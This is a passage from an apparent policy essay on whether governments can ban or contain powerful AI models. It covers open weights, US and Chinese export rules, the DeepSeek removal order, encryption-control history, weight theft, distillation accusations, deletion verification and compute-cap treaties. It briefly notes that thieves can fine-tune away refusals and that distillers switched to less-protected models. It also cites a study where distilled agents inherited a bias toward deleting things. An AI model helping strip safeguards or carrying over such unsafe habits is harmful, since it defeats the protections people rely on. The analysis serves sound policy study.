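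Some developers have become more cautious anyway. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen without the weights, and that Tencent removed cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. They link these decisions, and Moonshot's changes to Kimi, to the government's draft ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. The draft probably played a part, but the companies had other reasons too. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights in August, two months before the draft appeared. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, has said that models will soon be able to do real harm in cybersecurity and biology. Companies can also charge for access if they keep their weights private, and ChinaTalk describes openness as having cost Chinese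 developers revenue.

Alibaba's decision gives a government much more control than Tencent's. If Qwen runs only on servers that Alibaba controls, Beijing can have it switched off. A developer that publishes a weakened model has to hope nobody restores what it removed. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing material about cyberattacks from the training data is a good compromise between cost and effectiveness, but that no current method eliminates the risk. Someone who has the weights can collect similar material and fine-tune the model on it. The skill and data this requires would stop many casual users, but probably not a well-funded group.

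The United States cannot order Moonshot to withhold its weights, but it can make the company's work harder. One option under consideration was the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. In June 2026 Reuters reported that an interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek and many other Chinese companies the year before, but that the Trump administration was holding off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Listing a company restricts what suppliers may sell to it but does not forbid Americans to download its models, so listing Moonshot would have done little to restrict K3.

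The rule on renting out advanced chips abroad, which took effect on 19 November, may have more effect on future models. The Business Times cites people familiar with Moonshot who expect the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if the company loses all its overseas computing power. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to the middle of 2027. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was due in November and may not appear until the first quarter of 2027 or later, though one source attributes the delay partly to American companies' measures against distillation. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely on foreign data centres more heavily than others, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use Huawei's chips. The predicted delays are estimates,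 most of them from anonymous sources, and K3 will remain as available as before even if they happen.

### Download sites and cloud companies

Most people get open weights from a repository, a website that stores models and lets users search for them. The best-known one, Hugging Face, is an American company, so a US court or agency could order it to take a model down. New users would lose the easiest way to find and download the model. Hugging Face has also removed models on its own initiative. In 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a small model a YouTuber had trained on posts from an abusive internet forum, but people who already had the file posted copies elsewhere.

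The same would happen with K3, though its size would make distribution more expensive. Ten thousand downloads of a one-terabyte file add up to ten petabytes of traffic. File-sharing networks such as BitTorrent spread that cost by having users pass pieces of the file to each other, which also leaves no central server for a court to shut down. Chinese repositories such as Alibaba's ModelScope are also beyond the reach of an American order. Even a cooperative repository that blocked uploads by their hash would miss fine-tuned or compressed versions.

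Cloud companies are a more promising target for enforcement. Many customers use open-weight models through a cloud provider, paying for each request, instead of downloading them. The Straits Times reports that Z.ai sells its models through Amazon Web Services (AWS). If the US government banned these models, Amazon could remove them within a day, and every customer using them through AWS would have to find a replacement.

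But cloud companies also rent out plain servers, where customers can install whatever they like. The provider can see who is paying and how many chips they use, but it doesn't normally inspect their files, and customers can encrypt them. To enforce a ban on these servers, a government would have to require cloud companies to ask customers what they are running, and would have to punish customers who lie. That would probably work with an established business, which has auditors, insurers and employees who might report it, but it would be far less effective against a criminal who rents sixteen chips for a weekend under a false name.

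A ban would be hardest to enforce against private owners. Governments prosecute people for possessing forbidden files, such as images of child abuse, and online services help the police by checking uploads against the hashes of known images. These checks wouldn't detect a copy of K3 on an offline computer. The police might still find it while investigating another crime, and the threat of prosecution would deter some people, but no government could expect to find most of the copies.

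### The order against DeepSeek

A government can control its own computers more easily than anyone else's. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) describes Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01, which the US Department of Homeland Security issued on 24 July and published on 20 October. The order bars civilian agencies from buying anything from DeepSeek or its affiliates and requires them to remove what they already have. The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence issued parallel orders for their own systems. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek.

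The most important part of the civilian order for open weights is the requirement that agencies also remove "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", as quoted in The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). The orders for military and intelligence systems are narrower, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). The civilian order seems to cover R1 1776, which the American company Perplexity released in 2025 after retraining DeepSeek's published weights to answer questions that the original model avoided for political reasons. An official using a tool built on R1 1776 might not know that the model came from DeepSeek.

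The government relies on its suppliers to find such cases. According to The Legal 500, many contractors must make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors have supplied DeepSeek products or used them in government work, and must report any such supply or use within three business days of finding it. This method is practical because a contractor that hides something may lose its government business. It is less reliable when a subcontractor has fine-tuned and renamed a model without keeping records. Contractors may also disagree about whether a model trained on DeepSeek's answers, but containing none of its weights, counts as "developed using DeepSeek implementations".

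The order's stated reasons apply mainly to DeepSeek's own online service. Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies* (2026) quotes a passage about "DeepSeek-hosted instances of their models", which collect personal information from users and may track them. The Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, also warned that officials' prompts could end up on servers in China, where the state can demand access to them. An agency that ran the weights on its own isolated server would avoid these problems. The department also raises the possibility of malware in the models themselves, but the research it cites concerned DeepSeek's iPhone app. Banning local copies as well makes the rule simpler to apply, but it also removes some installations that pose little of the risk Mullin described.

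An agency can ask for an exception if it has a compelling reason, such as a critical task it could not otherwise perform. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency decides these requests, and Homeland Security will review the order every year, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*.

Perhaps few officials were using DeepSeek before the ban. In June 2025 FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened* reported that the Department of Agriculture had recorded only one attempt to reach the service since blocking it in January. The Transportation Department at first had some trouble blocking all the relevant web addresses. These filters stop connections to DeepSeek's website but would not detect its weights on an agency's own server. If demand was as low in other agencies, the order deprived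 few people of a tool they wanted, and its success there would be little evidence of how well a ban would work on a model that people badly want.

### How the controls on encryption ended

The United States faced a similar case in the 1990s, when it tried to control the export of encryption software, which many people wanted. This software scrambles a message so that only the intended recipient can read it. The government classed strong encryption as a munition, and anyone who wanted to export it needed a licence.

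In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free encryption program for ordinary computers. Others put it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. Meanwhile, the MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book, since the export rules did not restrict printed matter. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed edition of a newer version and turned it back into working software. K3 is too large to print and scan this way. At one character per weight and five thousand characters per page, its two trillion weights would fill 400 million pages. But nobody needs to print K3, because the file is already on computers around the world.

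Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him that the controls required him to get a licence, and in 1995 he sued. A federal district court ruled in his favour, holding that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US constitution. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little chance of prompt review by a judge.

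The panel's ruling never became a lasting precedent, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion and agreed to have a larger group of judges rehear the case. In January 2000, the government changed its rules to let people export publicly available encryption source code without a licence if they notified the government, and to let companies sell most consumer encryption products abroad after a single review. The rehearing did not take place. The lawsuits had put pressure on the government, but software companies that were losing foreign customers had also done so, and the rise of online shopping had made strong encryption a commercial necessity.

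Export controls on encryption had a large effect on what companies sold but very little on what a determined individual could get. They failed to contain PGP, which people who think a ban on open weights would be futile can cite as evidence. Their opponents can cite the deliberately weak encryption that American companies put into the browsers they sold abroad for most of the 1990s. Millions of people used these weak versions because they came with the product, although PGP was free. The encryption used 40-bit keys, of which there are only about a trillion, and in 1997 a Berkeley student, Ian Goldberg, found one by trial and error in three and a half hours. Some websites still accepted export-grade encryption in 2015, when researchers discovered that attackers could exploit it.

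### Whether weights are speech

If Congress banned the publication of powerful weights, developers would probably sue on the same grounds as Bernstein. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections either way.

The argument for protecting weights is that researchers publish them to share their work with other researchers, who study and build on them much as programmers do with source code. In 2000 another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held in *Junger v. Daley* that source code is protected because it conveys ideas about programming. Weights are closer to object code, because nobody can read two trillion numbers and understand them. The Ninth Circuit panel had stressed that its ruling was narrow and did not treat all software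 as expressive.

A court could accept that model weights are speech and still uphold a ban on publishing them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that even object code can be speech. But it upheld an order that a magazine take down DeCSS, a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs, because the law was aimed at what the program did and not at any idea it expressed. The government has to show that such a law serves an important interest and does not restrict much more speech than necessary. Courts seem most likely to take the same approach to weights. More capable models would strengthen the government's case, since the harm it wanted to prevent would be greater.

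How a ban works may matter more than the legal status of weights. American courts distrust rules that require people to get permission before they speak, and they usually insist on clear criteria, a quick decision and access to a judge. A private letter like the one that stopped Fable 5 provides none of these. A law that specified a tested capability, set a deadline for the regulator and let developers appeal would have a much better chance of surviving in court.

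A ban on foreign weights could also conflict with Americans' right to receive information from abroad, which the Supreme Court recognised in 1965 when it struck down a law on foreign political mail. In January 2025, however, the Court upheld a law that forbade app stores and hosting companies to distribute the Chinese-owned app TikTok unless its owner sold it. Because the law did not punish users, it is a useful model for a ban that targets repositories and cloud companies. But the Court relied on the risk that China would collect Americans' data. That reasoning would apply to DeepSeek's online service but hardly at all to a copy of its weights on a user's own machine.

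The Constitution gives a government much more freedom to restrict its own use of software, so the DeepSeek order faces fewer objections of this kind. China's draft faces none because Chinese developers have no comparable way to challenge it.

### Where the users would go

In *Where the Weight Lies* (2026), Meyers and co-authors Jennifer Tridgell and Chinmayi Sharma ask whether anyone could implement a ban on open weights at all. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Khawam accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

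Both sides can be right because they often have different bans in mind. Nobody can remove K3 from every private disk, but a government could remove it from the main repositories and cloud catalogues under its jurisdiction, and make it too risky for companies to sell products based on it. Most users would then give it up, since they would rather use a convenient service than run servers. Private owners could still fine-tune K3 and connect it to better tools, but they would not receive K4 if Moonshot kept it private. Within a year or two, K3 may fall well behind the newest hosted models, although it will still be as able to find software vulnerabilities as it was at release.

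Critics reply that instead of simply stopping, users might switch to another model, run a private copy or buy a renamed version from a less scrupulous company, and the authorities would then know less about what they were doing. The provider of a hosted model can look for misuse in its logs. The Business Times reports, for instance, that Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation campaigns. Someone who runs K3 at home leaves no such record. Ding and Anderson say this is part of why open weights attract hackers, who can run them locally and change their settings. They also cite the security company CrowdStrike's finding that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. So investigators can sometimes learn from victims that such a model was used, but only after an attack.

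The evidence that bans cause this kind of shift is weaker. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that the DeepSeek order names no other Chinese developer, although national security officials have similar worries about Kimi and Qwen. An agency that removed DeepSeek could therefore switch to either of them without breaking the order. But nobody has reported that agencies did so, and if few agencies used DeepSeek, there was little to replace.

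In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries other than the United States. Foreign companies had clearly learned to make products that American companies could not freely sell abroad. Some would have done so without the US export controls, and many of their products were openly on sale, so the survey shows more about lost American business than about hidden use. The surge in VPN and Tor use during Italy's ChatGPT ban is better evidence of hidden use, though those users were trying to reach a service that was still running.

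I expect that a ban on a popular open model would move some users to permitted models and others out of the authorities' sight. Ordinary businesses would mostly switch to a permitted model, which the authorities could supervise as well as the old one. Criminals and intelligence services would keep their copies, but many of them were already running the model privately, so the ban would not make them much harder to see. The authorities would lose the most visibility over users such as small companies and hobbyists who switched from a public service to an unlicensed one. The size of this group would depend on how much better the banned model was than the lawful alternatives.

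Greater capability would widen that gap and make a ban harder to sustain once the weights were public. But it might make the model harder to run, at least at first. When developers scale up training, they usually increase weights and data in roughly equal proportion, so a model trained with a hundred times the computation would have about ten times the weights and ten times the training data. A successor to K3 on this scale would have twenty trillion weights. At four bits each, they would fill ten terabytes, or the memory of 125 H100s. Very few individuals could run such a model, so an order to cloud companies and data centres would cover most of the places where it could operate.

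Governments could not count on this for long. Chips gain memory with each generation, and if Z.ai's claim about GLM-5.4 is right, a better design can cut the number of weights by more than half. A vastly more capable model might also be no larger than K3 if its abilities came from better methods. People who had saved the file could wait until they had the hardware to run it. If one group could cause a catastrophe by misusing a model, a ban that begins after publication comes too late, even if it stops nearly everyone else from using it.

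## Theft, imitation and the problem of proving deletion

Alibaba kept the weights of its latest Qwen model to itself, so Beijing can still have that model switched off. It loses this control if anyone else gets the weights or trains a model with the same abilities. An outsider can steal the weights, or distill the model by training another one on its answers. To eliminate a model entirely, a government also has to establish that no copy is left.

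### Stolen and leaked weights

The best-known leaks of model weights came through people who had permission to use them. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them on an internet forum. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of Mistral's models. No leading developer appears to have announced the theft of its flagship model's weights, but this is weak evidence that none has happened, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the owner may never notice.

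The usual reference on the subject is a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND. The security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, summarises it in *Securing AI Model Weights*. According to the summary, the researchers identified 38 kinds of attack, estimated which attackers could carry out each one, and defined five security levels. A company at the first level (SL1) can keep out amateurs, and one at SL2 can keep out professionals looking for easy targets. SL3 should stop organised criminals and disloyal employees. SL4 should withstand the routine operations of the most capable states, and SL5 their top-priority operations.

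Leading developers disclose little about where they stand on this scale, and none appears to have claimed SL5 in 2026. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections in May 2025, it expected them to stop criminals, corporate spies and untargeted state hacking. It excluded state programmes that single out Anthropic, so it was aiming for roughly SL3. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 controls to bring developers to SL5 by 2028 or 2029, which suggests its drafters think no one has reached that level yet.

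Security also has to hold for as long as the weights are worth stealing. Suppose four companies each have a model that a government may later want to ban, and each has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its weights secret for a year. If the risks are independent, the chance that all four succeed for five years is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent. With a 99 per cent chance per year, it is about 82 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but even a small annual risk adds up over time because nobody can reverse a theft.

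Someone who steals a model's weights gets all of its capabilities. RAND says the thief has a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse" the model, since they can run it in private and fine-tune away its refusals. The classifiers that screen Fable 5's conversations are separate systems, so they would not come with the weights.

The thief does miss out on later versions and much of the knowledge needed to make them. That knowledge is spread across source code, documents, experiments and people's heads. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 kinds of attack on it and notes that a brief conversation can convey some insights. A company could therefore guard its weights perfectly and still lose the methods that would let a rival train a similar model at lower cost.

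### The accusations of distillation

Distillation requires no break-in, because the provider sells the model's answers. Anthropic does not offer its models in China and forbids customers to use them to train competitors. On 10 June 2026 its head of policy, Sarah Heck, wrote to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, accusing Alibaba of distilling Claude. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* quotes the letter, in which Heck calls the campaign "the largest known distillation attack on Anthropic to date". She said that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts.

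Anthropic had accused three smaller companies in February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), and raised its figures sharply in September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The table gives Anthropic's counts. The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so Alibaba's figures should not be added together.

| Company accused | Period | Exchanges, according to Anthropic |
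|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Before 23 February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
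| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |

Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence. In February it cited network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors. Some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders cannot check this without the underlying records. Anthropic also has an interest in the accusation, since Heck asked Congress to penalise the laboratories and tighten their access to American chips. But the story also has a downside for a company preparing to sell shares. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock-market listings, told Fortune (2026) that investors might conclude Anthropic cannot defend its lead, and he expected this worry to outweigh any benefit.

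The US government supports the accusation. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and say the Chinese government probably knew about it.

Some details in the agencies' account are doubtful. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025. They also say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, as the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had said in July (Gokce (2026), in *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’*). Fable 5 was on sale for three days in June and again from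 1 July, and K3 came out in July. Moonshot therefore had at most a few weeks to use data from Fable 5, which is enough time to refine a nearly finished model but hardly enough to build one.

The Chinese commerce ministry called the American claims groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Its spokesperson said that distillation is common practice and that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. This is more a defence of the practice than a denial that Chinese companies used it. Moonshot declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*.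 They quote Tian Feng, a former research director at the Chinese company SenseTime, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".

### How much ability an imitation gains

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much the imitators gained. If each exchange produced a thousand tokens, 28.8 million exchanges would total about 29 billion. Heron, the imaginary model from the first section, was trained on 20 trillion, about seven hundred times as many. An imitator therefore has to start with a capable model of its own and use the answers to improve it. Training a model with 100 billion active weights on those answers would take less than a five-thousandth of the 10^26 FLOP threshold.

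Independent experiments suggest the gains can be large but uneven. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on worked solutions from three commercial models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model's score rose from under 1 per cent to between 52 and 55 per cent. Training on questions and final answers alone raised the score to only about 3 per cent, so most of the gain came from training on the reasoning.

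On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, the student scored between 12 and 16 per cent after training on the worked solutions, compared with 11 per cent after training on plain questions and answers. The GSM8K result also probably overstates how much ability the student acquired. Meta's instruction-tuned version of the same model scores nearly 78 per cent on that test, so part of the gain must have come from learning how to set out an answer.

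*Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tests a more active method, in which a small model attempts long tasks and consults a stronger model without access to its weights. With the full method, the small model scored 59.8 on the paper's main test. A version that only imitated the stronger model's responses scored 55.4, and one that learned only from its own unaided successes scored 52.1. Practice alone accounted for much of the result, and copying added only about three points. On other software tasks, a student with nine billion weights came within 0.3 points of a model with 35 billion. That is a useful gain for a small model, but the larger model was far behind the most capable models.

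An imitation can also pick up habits that nobody wanted to copy. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes training student models on the output of agents biased towards deleting things. Students in one group chose deletion in 35.5 per cent of cases, against 1.2 per cent at baseline, though separate training runs ranged from 9 to 60 per cent. Anthropic says that its safeguards do not carry over to a distilled model, and that distillation can pass on dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when few of the answers used for training concern those subjects. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because general reasoning helps with almost every task.

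None of these experiments measures what the Chinese companies gained, but the gap between their models and the best American ones puts a rough limit on it. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the UK AI Security Institute found that the best open Chinese models trail the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025. The companies' own research and chips helped to narrow that gap, and distillation may have helped too, but the companies had still not caught up.

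For a ban, the main difference between distillation and theft is that distillation depends on continued access to the model. Once the provider stops serving the model, nobody can collect more answers from it, but the answers already collected remain. Twenty-nine billion tokens of text take up a little over 100 gigabytes, which is easier to store than the weights of a large model and just as easy to copy.

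Providers can also make distillation less rewarding while a model is on sale. Anthropic says that Z.ai tried to extract Fable's cyber abilities, gave up because the safeguards had degraded its results, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, whose safeguards Z.ai's employees thought were weaker. If this account is right, safeguards work, but a determined imitator can switch to whichever similar model is least protected.

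### Why a developer cannot prove that it has deleted a model

Suppose Heron's weights have never left its developer, two rival governments agree it is too dangerous to keep, and the developer deletes it. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that the foreign government still could not verify the deletion. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to advanced AI development.

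His argument begins with ordinary training, in which a large run keeps many copies of the weights on different chips at once and the developer regularly saves checkpoints. If Heron's training lasted ninety days and its developer saved the weights four times a day, the run would have produced 360 checkpoints, and those from the last weeks would be nearly as capable as the final model. Inspectors could watch the developer wipe every disk it declared, but they could not prove that it had declared them all.

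Tamper-proof records of the training run would help, but Barnett points out that someone might still extract weights from the hardware without the records showing it, and that this would be easier for the developer than for any outsider. A copy might also have left the company before surveillance began. He concludes that verifiable deletion is an unsolved problem and that governments should prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models, since training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips and is far easier to police than a model's use.

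Arms inspectors have dealt with a similar problem for physical weapons. After South Africa said it had dismantled its six nuclear weapons, inspectors checked by comparing its declared stock of enriched uranium with its production records. Any uranium in a hidden bomb would have been missing from the stock. Copying a file leaves the original intact, so a similar check would not reveal a hidden copy of Heron.

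Barnett cites the START treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections despite deep distrust. The treaties are a good precedent for letting inspectors in, but a poor guide to what inspectors of AI models could establish. A few hidden missiles would hardly have changed the nuclear balance, and building more took years. Someone with one hidden copy of Heron could make a thousand more in a day.

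The argument is much weaker when the developer wants to comply and only its own government needs convincing. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo company Everalbum to delete facial-recognition models built with users' pictures, and to confirm the deletion in writing. A regulator can support such an order by questioning staff under oath, rewarding whistleblowers and prosecuting anyone who lies. If a cooperative developer encrypts every stored copy in advance, destroying the keys makes all of them useless, including any it has forgotten. The main remaining risk is an unencrypted copy that somebody took without the developer's knowledge.

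A state that wants to keep a copy needs only a disk and a few trusted officials, whom it can protect with its own police and secrecy laws. Its rivals would have to rely on defectors, intercepted messages or signs that somebody was running the model. Barnett's conclusion seems right in this case, and it also affects honest states, which may be unable to prove that they deleted their copies. Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 without keeping adequate records, and could not convince the United States that they were gone. After the 2003 invasion, American search teams found no stockpiles.

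Deletion can be worth ordering even when nobody can prove that it is complete. It leaves fewer places to steal the model from, and it stops the developer's own staff from using the model openly. A state that kept a hidden copy would also need a lot of computing power to run thousands of instances, and its rivals might detect that. But a ban can make a hidden copy more valuable. Without a ban, newer models would soon overtake stolen or secretly kept weights. If a treaty stops everyone else from training better models, the state that cheated could have the best model in the world for years.

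### Whether defence can keep pace

The more capable a model is, the more a thief gains by stealing it instead of spending the money and time to match it. Governments that had left AI companies alone might therefore make stealing a vastly more capable model a top priority, and companies that had prepared only for criminals would then need SL5.

Better models also help defenders. A developer can use its strongest model to look for flaws in its own systems before outsiders have access to it, much as Anthropic's partners used Mythos 5 for defensive work. But Anthropic reported in September that individuals were using AI to run hacking campaigns that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. A criminal group with such help may have abilities that RAND's scale assigns to states, so a company that met SL3 in 2024 may need stronger protection against the same criminals today.

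The outcome probably depends on the kind of attack. AI could find and repair software flaws quickly, which would favour a developer that acts first. It can do less about a trusted employee who works for a foreign government, or about insecure buildings and hardware. A model could improve a hundredfold before its developer finished building a safer data centre. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* gives priority to facilities, hardware and staffing because companies have to plan these years ahead.

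Developers can defend against distillation more simply by selling access to fewer people. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview, neither of which is available to the general public. Restricting a far more capable model in this way would probably protect it, but the developer would give up most of its customers, and a competitor with a similar model might not restrict access to it.

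## Banning training while its cost falls

A government that prevents a training run never has to hunt for copies of the model or ask a rival to prove that it has deleted them. It also has far fewer places to watch, because training a frontier model takes hundreds or thousands of times as many chips as running one copy. A large training run lasts for weeks or months, so an inspector who arrives after it has started may still be able to stop it before it finishes.

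A ban on training weakens as developers find better methods and data, which keep making training cheaper. A compute limit that rules out a dangerous model today may permit an equally dangerous one a few years later.

### The ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty

Barnett's colleagues at MIRI have written out what a treaty banning training might look like. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

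The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require advance approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would need no approval. For a run that needs approval, the developer would have to submit its code and open its training data to inspection, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The run could use only techniques on an approved list. People could keep using models that predate the treaty but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

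Training Heron, the imaginary model from the first section, took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which would be 120 times the limit of 10^24. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 real models that had passed the limit by the middle of 2025, including DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24. They deliberately set the limit below the existing frontier because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because a low limit leaves some room for methods to improve. They describe their numbers as best guesses.

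Outsiders cannot see how many operations a computer has performed, so the draft also limits chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. Under favourable conditions, 16 H100s could perform 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in two years. Someone who stayed under the chip limit could therefore train small models in private, but would need a long time to break the ban.

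Other proposals would restrict developers less. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) suggests a cap of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher than MIRI's, and a limit on how fast a finished model may run. Andrea Miotti and colleagues rely heavily on licences. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares these two plans with six others, including MIRI's. Aguirre and Miotti would both license developers and require official approval before training, but only the MIRI draft, of the eight proposals, would move chips into monitored facilities.

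The lower the cap, the more organisations a government has to watch. If an H100 performs 10^15 operations a second and a training run uses 40 per cent of that, a 90-day run needs about 320,000 chips to reach 10^27 FLOP and about 320 to reach 10^24. Aguirre's cap of 10^27 would be far easier to enforce and would cost the industry much less, but it would also allow models larger than almost anything in use.

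No government currently checks developers' training compute figures independently. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP triggers extra duties for developers but does not ban anything. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the threshold relies on developers' own reports, as did the American reporting rule that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

### How fast the cost falls

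Barnett estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $33 million a year from now at the low end of that range, and less than $2 million at the high end.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post by Anson Ho, explains where such figures come from. One of the two main methods is to find models that reached the same level of performance with less and less training computation, and measure how quickly the requirement fell. This is simple, but few models qualify, so a single pair can distort the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training computation. If that rate lasted a year, the computation required would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million.

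The other method fits a statistical model to the relationship between computation, performance and release date. Ho and colleagues did this in 2024 and estimated a factor of 3 a year. With later data, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 64. Their model assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

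More recent estimates tend to be higher. In a 2025 study, Ho and others estimated a factor of 6 with their main approach and 20 with an alternative. Scher separately estimated 20 the same year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200. Ho's own best guess is 10, with an interval of 2 to 50. A factor of 60 is therefore possible, but it is well above the central estimates in his post.

The estimates also differ because researchers count different things. Some cover only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Others include some of the gains from post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason. Public data on post-training are so scarce that nobody has measured its rate of progress well.

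Better data may account for much of what people call algorithmic progress. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared improvements in model design from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model, with improvements in training data over a similar period. The older data set consisted of about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Newer ones draw on scrapes of the whole internet, which developers filter with software trained to recognise useful text. On a reading of the results that Patel and Han call naive, most progress between 2019 and 2024 came from the data. That would make a ban harder to enforce, because people can copy and reuse a good data set.

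Distillation inflates the estimates in a different way. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the original BERT model's performance with only 3 per cent of its training computation. But the usual way of counting leaves out the computation needed to train BERT first. A developer trying to build a banned model that nobody had trained before would have no such teacher model.

### How long a fixed limit lasts

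Suppose a capability needs C0 operations today, and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it needs C0/g^t. An operator who can perform C operations can therefore reach the capability after

t = ln(C0/C) / ln(g) years.

Suppose the best model today took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and a government bans anything equally capable. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40 per cent utilisation, performs about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, a sixteenth of what that model took. If the compute needed to reach the same capability falls threefold a year, the cluster could train an equally capable model in 90 days after about 2.5 years (ln(16)/ln(3)).

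The table gives the same calculation for smaller clusters, and for a model that would take a hundred times as much computation to train with today's methods, which is the first section's standard for a "vastly more capable" model.

| Computation needed today | Cluster | Years at 3× a year | Years at 6× | Years at 60× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 10,000 H100s | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
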